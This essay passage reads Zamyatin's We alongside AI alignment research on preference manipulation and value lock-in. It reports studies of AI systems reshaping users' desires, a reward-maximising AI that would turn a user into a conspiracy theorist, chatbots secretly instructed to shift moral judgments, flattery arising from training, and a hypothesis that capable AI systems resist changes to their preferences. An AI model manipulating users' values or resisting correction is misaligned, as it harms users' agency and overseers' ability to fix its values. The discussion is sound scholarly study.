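AI alignment researchers do not appear to have written about the Operation itself, so any comparison with their work is an interpretation. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) comes closest. It ends with *We*, but it focuses on the novel's society of perfectly predictable people, who make no mistakes and cannot grow, and does not mention the X-rays used in the Operation.

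They criticize intent alignment, which means making an AI system try to do what its users intend. They argue that such a system could understand its users perfectly and still harm them, because it can influence what they intend. It may be easier for the system to make people want simpler things than to solve a hard human problem.

They illustrate this with simulations in which a person chooses repeatedly among four actions. In the first, the actions yield 1, 4, 10 or 100 points, with probabilities of 100, 25, 10 and 1 per cent, so each is worth one point on average. The person picks at random, and an AI watches 10,000 choices and estimates what each action is worth. The AI should rank each action best about a quarter of the time, but the shares were 23, 28, 31 and 18 per cent, so it had formed preferences that the person did not have.

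In the next simulation, the value of each action to the person also drifts at random, representing the influence of the wider world. Without an AI, the person keeps choosing all four actions. Mitelut and colleagues then add an AI that recommends whatever it thinks the person values most, and each recommendation nudges that value by 1/200 of the size of the random influence. Over time the person ends up choosing only one action, and collects far more reward from it than they collected before from all four. An AI that knows only the person's original values slows the loss of options but does not stop it. A hard limit on how far the AI can shift any value preserves the options.

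Such a small nudge can matter because random influences partly cancel out. After 10,000 steps, nudges of 1/200 in a constant direction add up to 50 units, which is similar in size to the net change of about 100 that random pushes of one unit typically leave. However, the researchers built the nudge into the model, so the simulation shows what follows if recommendations make people value the recommended thing more, but not how often real systems have that effect.

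The result resembles the example of the ten desires, since the person ends up more satisfied and wants fewer things. As a remedy, Mitelut and colleagues propose scoring an AI's actions separately for their effect on people's future options, with a penalty for every goal lost. On that measure, deleting four desires would count as a loss even if satisfaction reached 100 per cent.

They answer several objections to their proposal:

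- To the objection that nobody could calculate an action's effects on everyone's future options, they concede that a perfect calculation may be impossible and suggest checking actions against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a start.
- They admit that protecting agency would slow AI down, and have no solution to this.
- Critics may doubt that AI could alter basic drives such as hunger. They partly agree, but think that most other goals are easier to change, and that people could keep the feeling of being in control after losing most of the control itself.
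- Perhaps giving up agency for a safer life is a natural bargain, like the one that single cells made when they joined larger organisms. They ask who would have the right to accept it on everyone's behalf, and whether handing over control to AI could ever be safe.

The last objection is a milder version of the Benefactor's argument, and the paper's reply to it is incomplete. A trustworthy AI and a fair vote might satisfy both of the paper's questions, but I-330 would still object because she wants to do her own wanting. Elsewhere, the paper comes closer to her view by treating agency as a necessary part of well-being.

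*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes the problem of D-503's approval. Alignment methods usually represent what a person wants as a fixed reward function, a rule that scores each outcome. The paper instead lets the function depend on the person's state of mind, which the AI's actions can alter. In one example, an AI can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories. Bob currently scores this at minus 100, but he would score it at plus 100 once it had turned him into a conspiracy theorist. An AI that maximizes the total of Bob's scores as he gives them will convert him, because it loses 100 points on the first step but gains 100 on each later one, which puts it 100 points ahead by the third.

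A government that added up D-503's daily satisfaction in the same way would operate on him as early as possible. Judging only by his final opinion would be worse, since Carroll and colleagues warn this gives an AI "carte blanche" to influence people. They think a common way of training chatbots resembles this approach, because people rate the answers after reading them, and that this may help explain why chatbots flatter. Judging by a person's first opinion has the opposite fault, since a therapy chatbot that did so might keep encouraging the unhealthy habits of thought its user started with.

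Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find that each either rewards bad influence or is too cautious to be practical. The strictest requires that every possible version of the person, before and after, do at least as well by their own standards as if the AI had done nothing. The Operation fails this test because D-503 would reject it on the evening of the announcement. But much of education might fail too, and in Bob's case the rule permits the AI only to do nothing. The same numbers can also fit a different story in which the influence seems welcome, so the mathematics alone can't distinguish a good change from a bad one. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) similarly concludes that an AI's designers need to know how a preference changed before deciding whether to respect the change.

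Recent experiments suggest that conversations with AI change what people value, though their results differ on how long the effect lasts. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to shift their ratings. When the chatbot argued for stricter judgments, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one, so the researchers infer that they had not noticed its influence.

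The sample was small, and the chatbot always pushed low ratings up and high ratings down, which is how extreme ratings tend to drift anyway. Teng and colleagues report checks that ruled out this drift as the explanation. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), where the AI had no instructions to persuade and left the decision to the participant, the change in people's priorities was temporary.

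Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to imposed treatment in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. They asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. Five minutes with the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, including those who had asked for a human. In a 28-day study with OpenAI, 981 people talked to an AI every day, and their preferences shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations were personal. Some of these people came to favour something they had not chosen, as D-503 did, but unlike him they may simply have learned that it was better than they expected, and they could still change their minds.

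Some researchers now treat this kind of influence as a central problem of alignment. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), Kanwal and Tran argue that alignment should be about regulating how AI systems affect the development of human preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far a system may shift someone's preferences, both in total and in a single step. Both limits are relative to a baseline, which for an AI tutor might be the effect of a human tutor. The Operation would break any reasonable version of either limit. But the limits apply only to the size and speed of a change, so they could allow a slow and slight manipulation and might forbid a book recommendation that changed someone's life.

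## Permanence and value lock-in

The One State already executes rebels, but execution only removes people who have rebelled, and the Guardians have to find them first. The Operation acts earlier, because a person has to picture a different way of living before she can want one. If nobody could picture one, there would be no future rebels, so the newspaper's promise of a cure "Forever!" is political as well as medical. In Record 31 of Zamiatin, the newspaper comes close to admitting this when it warns that imagination drives people "farther and farther", and that "farther" may begin where happiness ends.

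This reasoning has a gap, because people can want to escape pain without imagining life without it, so a patient might still lash out at a guard. But organising a movement takes imagination, since someone has to plan it and recruits need some idea of what they are joining. The Operation also seems to supply the State with defenders. In Record 37, after the Wall comes down, a mass of operated Numbers marches west, and about fifty armed rebels set out to surround them.

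### The last number

Before he hears of the Operation, D-503 already believes the One State is permanent. In Record 30, I-330 tells him the Mephi plan to seize the *Integral*. He protests that this would be a revolution, and that revolutions are now impossible because "our revolution was the last one". She asks him, as a mathematician, to name the last number. He says this is absurd because there are infinitely many numbers, and she asks how there can then be a last revolution.

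D-503 falls back on asking what the point would be when everyone is already happy. I-330 supposes that they are, and asks, "What further?" He calls this a child's question, and she replies that children are the only courageous philosophers. He insists that nothing comes further and begins to explain that everything in the world is evenly distributed, but she interrupts him at "evenly", which she takes to mean entropy. Two records earlier, she had described entropy as the force that leads to "happy equilibrium", and energy as the force that destroys equilibrium and keeps everything in painful motion. She now argues that if everything has reached the same temperature, somebody has to cause an explosion.

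D-503 replies that the founders of the One State did exactly that in the Two Hundred Years' War. I-330 agrees and thinks they were right, but says they were mistaken to believe afterwards that they were the last number. She compares them to Galileo, who knew that the earth goes round the sun but not that the whole solar system goes round some other centre. When D-503 asks about the Mephi, she says they know for now that there is no last number, but will "certainly forget it" when they grow old, and then they will fall like autumn leaves.

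The analogy between numbers and revolutions does not prove that there can be no last revolution. There is no last number because anyone can add one to any number, but nothing guarantees that people can follow every revolution with another. Russia had a last tsar, for example, even though there is no last number for counting tsars.

I-330's appeal to entropy undermines her case even more. In an isolated system, temperature differences even out and do not return, so the system does reach a final state unless new differences come from outside. The One State is about as isolated as a city can be, so blowing up the Wall is a sensible plan. But if a state conquered everything, there would be no outside for new differences to come from.

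I-330 wins the argument with D-503. His only evidence that his revolution was the last is that everybody knows it, and she shows that he has confused the latest with the last. She also applies the point to her own side, which the Benefactor never does. D-503's belief was false when he stated it, because I-330 was planning another revolution, but the Operation, which the State announces in the next record, might make it true.

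### Zamyatin's essay and the man in the washroom

A couple of years later, Zamyatin made the same case in his own name in *On Literature, Revolution and Entropy* (Zamyatin, 1961, in English translation), using the exchange about the last number as his epigraph. *Evgeny Zamiatin* (Johnson, 2024) dates the Russian essay to 1923 and quotes a critic named Barratt, who writes that I-330's argument about energy and entropy "virtually repeats" the essay's opening, although Zamyatin wrote the novel first.

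Zamyatin goes further than she does. In *Literature, Revolution and Entropy*, he calls revolution a cosmic law, like the conservation of energy, and expects that someone will find an exact formula for it. His examples include two dead stars colliding to form a new one and the mathematician Nikolai Lobachevsky breaking with Euclid's geometry. Entropy then cools whatever a revolution has set alight. In human thought, it takes the form of dogma, which hardens over an idea like a crust over molten rock, and only heretics can break it. Zamyatin concedes that heretics do harm in their own time. With some irony, he calls it "right and proper" that the French beheaded the revolutionary Gracchus Babeuf in 1797 for being 150 years early. But he thinks a society without heretics would have to invent some, whereas the One State wants to make them impossible.

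Zamyatin was not arguing for a return to the past. Suvin (2022), in *What Remains of Zamyatin's We After the Change of Leviathans?*, quotes a 1921 draft article in which Zamyatin calls socialism inevitable and says that, because it is no longer a utopia, writers now have to build new ones. He saw his own side's revolution much as I-330 sees the Two Hundred Years' War, as a revolution but not the final one.

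In the essay, Zamyatin declares that all truths are erroneous but exempts his "one and only" truth, that there is no final number. I-330 avoids this weakness because she expects even her own movement to forget that truth.

He also writes that weak-nerved minds need "a finite universe, a final integer". He had already portrayed such a mind in Record 39, where the man beside D-503 in the station washroom announces, as the city falls apart above them, that there is no infinity. The man, who has only one coefficient left to calculate, argues that if the universe were infinite, the average density of matter would be zero. Since it is not zero, he concludes that the universe must be finite and spherical, and therefore "everything is final, everything is simple".

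His argument works only if the amount of matter is limited, because an infinite universe with matter throughout can have any average density. D-503 doesn't notice this. He asks what lies where the finite universe ends, which is also a poor objection, because a finite universe can have no edge, like the surface of a ball. Einstein, whom Zamyatin praises in the essay, had proposed such a universe in 1917. Still, D-503 is now asking the child's question that he dismissed in Record 30, and the men on the stairs arrive before he gets an answer. His entry after the Operation contains no such question.

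### What lock-in would require

Some writers on AI use the term "value lock-in" for the kind of permanence that D-503 believed in. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define it as a change after which powerful actors, who might previously have ended up with many different values, all hold values from a much smaller range and are very unlikely to adopt any others for at least millions of years.

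Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman judge lock-in by how likely change is. They reject the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, on which lock-in means that key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. That definition depends on who is supposed to be able to change them, which is hard to specify if somebody has designed the inhabitants to dislike change. After the Operation, for example, nothing would physically prevent the Numbers from abolishing the Table of Hours, but they would be very unlikely to do it.

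"AGI and Lock-In" argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, would make lock-in feasible if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to it. The paper mostly leaves aside whether anyone would want lock-in. To achieve it, an institution would have to preserve its values exactly, act on them faithfully and prevent anyone from disrupting it. The One State falls short of all three requirements.

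Written rules preserve values badly because their authors die and can't be asked about new problems. Forethought proposes storing whole digital minds that understand the values and consulting them about difficult cases. Keeping copies in many places would protect these minds, since the chance that random damage corrupts most of the copies falls exponentially as their number grows. The One State instead relies on its Table, its newspaper and the Benefactor, who turns out to be a bald man with sweat on his head when D-503 finally looks up at him. The Operation does not solve the problem of preserving values, because it makes people less likely to think of new values but does not give them the State's. A cured rebel might keep the opinions she already had. That may be why the State condemns I-330 to death instead of curing her, though it may just want to punish her.

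Acting on the values faithfully is harder still, because governments have always had to delegate to people with their own desires. Coups often succeed because soldiers or police join in or stand aside. In the One State, the Guardian S- is working with the Mephi. U- informs on the plot to seize the *Integral* but leaves out I-330's name because she fears that D-503 would stop loving her.

An institution with AGI could replace people like these. It could test its AI systems in simulated situations, have them check one another and regularly reset them to a state it trusted. This assumes that someone learns how to give AI systems the intended values, although a dominant institution could use slow and expensive methods that would be useless in a race. *The Lock-In Phase Hypothesis* (2025) predicts that AI systems will resist changes to their preferences more strongly as they become more capable,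 and that the shift will be sudden. It proposes tests, such as measuring how much retraining it takes to reverse a system's refusals. If the prediction is right, AI systems would make steadier servants than S- or U-, but mistakes in their values would be harder to correct.

*AGI and Lock-in* comes closest to the Operation when it considers an institution so afraid of changing its mind that it stops all progress in philosophy. The One State has no AGI, so it tries to make people as reliable as machines, but it still depends on them. Somebody with imagination presumably had to discover the centre of imagination, and a cured population might never make another such discovery. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that a stagnant civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, but the One State also wants to send the *Integral* to planets it knows nothing about.

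To prevent disruption, an institution would need overwhelming power and enough surveillance to stop anyone from building terrible weapons or a rival state. The One State never had this much control. Some people stayed in the woods after the Two Hundred Years' War, and their descendants still live beyond the Wall, although most Numbers do not know it. When the *Integral* flies over them in Record 34, a man on deck insists he saw a face, and another man dismisses the claim.

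By the last page the Wall has a hole in it, and the State is holding one avenue with a temporary barrier of high-voltage waves. Even after a thousand years, its values were not locked in. This is little evidence about whether the Operation could have locked them in, because the revolt broke out before the doctors had treated everyone, and the journal ends soon afterwards. O-90 is still untreated, and her child may grow up outside the State's reach. A victory for the Mephi would not settle the question either, since I-330 expects them to become rigid too. Suvin reads the novel as the story of an education that the ending cuts short, but thinks its values should have inoculated the reader by then.

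### The case for locking something in

Some kinds of lock-in might be good. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that people might want to make basic human rights permanent, and that some stability may be necessary to keep bad values from taking over permanently. An institution could resist every change except those from sources it endorsed, such as democratic votes or moral reflection.

The Operation provides another argument for making some values permanent. If people today wanted only for future people to be satisfied, they would have no reason to object to deleting their descendants' unmet desires. To rule that out, they would have to insist on some value of their own, such as that later generations should be able to think for themselves. On this view, they should lock in idealised values, the ones they would hold if they knew more and had thought for longer, and use those to decide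 how much else may change.

One objection is that people a thousand years ago could have reasoned the same way, and many of them accepted slavery. A defender can reply that they might have rejected it after enough reflection, which is the reason for idealising values. But somebody still has to judge what people would want on reflection, and the Benefactor also claims to know what people have always wanted.

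Allowing laws to be revised does not fully address the worry about value lock-in. After operating on everyone, the One State could safely hold a free vote on every law, because nobody would think of an alternative to propose. A vote is meaningful only if voters keep their imagination. I-330 might therefore accept one permanent law, a ban on the Great Operation, because it would keep later revolutions possible.

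### Lock-in that nobody plans

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) investigates whether ordinary chatbot use could entrench beliefs. Chatbots learn opinions from people and repeat them to other people, who mistake the repeated opinions for independent evidence. Developers then train new versions on what those people write, which counts the same opinions again. Everyone's imagination would stay intact, so a stubborn heretic could still bring back a forgotten alternative, whereas the Operation would leave no heretics to do so.

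In Qiu and colleagues' mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown quantity. The people take their own noisy measurements and consult the AI, which pools everyone's current beliefs. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂, where a weight of 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is 1 or less, everybody eventually reaches the right answer. If it is more than 1, the group is certain to become confident in a wrong answer. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough for this to happen, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. However, the researchers note that people tend to trust a source less as the group behind it grows, and that fact-checking could pull the group back towards the truth.

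They also ran a simulation in which a small language model played 100 people with opinions from a Reddit debating forum. In each round, the simulated people consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which had summarised all their opinions. On all four topics the group converged near one end of the scale. In a debate about the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the average moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Real people may be harder to move than a language model instructed to trust an authority.

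Qiu and colleagues track this convergence as a fall in entropy, whereas I-330 complains that entropy is rising, but both are worried about convergence. In information theory, entropy is high when opinions vary, while in thermodynamics it is highest when everything is at the same temperature.

Their real-world evidence comes from 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models over a year through a third-party website. They measured the variety of ideas in users' messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards all three times a new version replaced an old one. Among the most active 1 per cent of users, all six measures also fell after such changes, but only two falls were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage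 evidence and are not certain what caused the drops. People may also have typed a narrower range of ideas into a chatbot without having fewer ideas.
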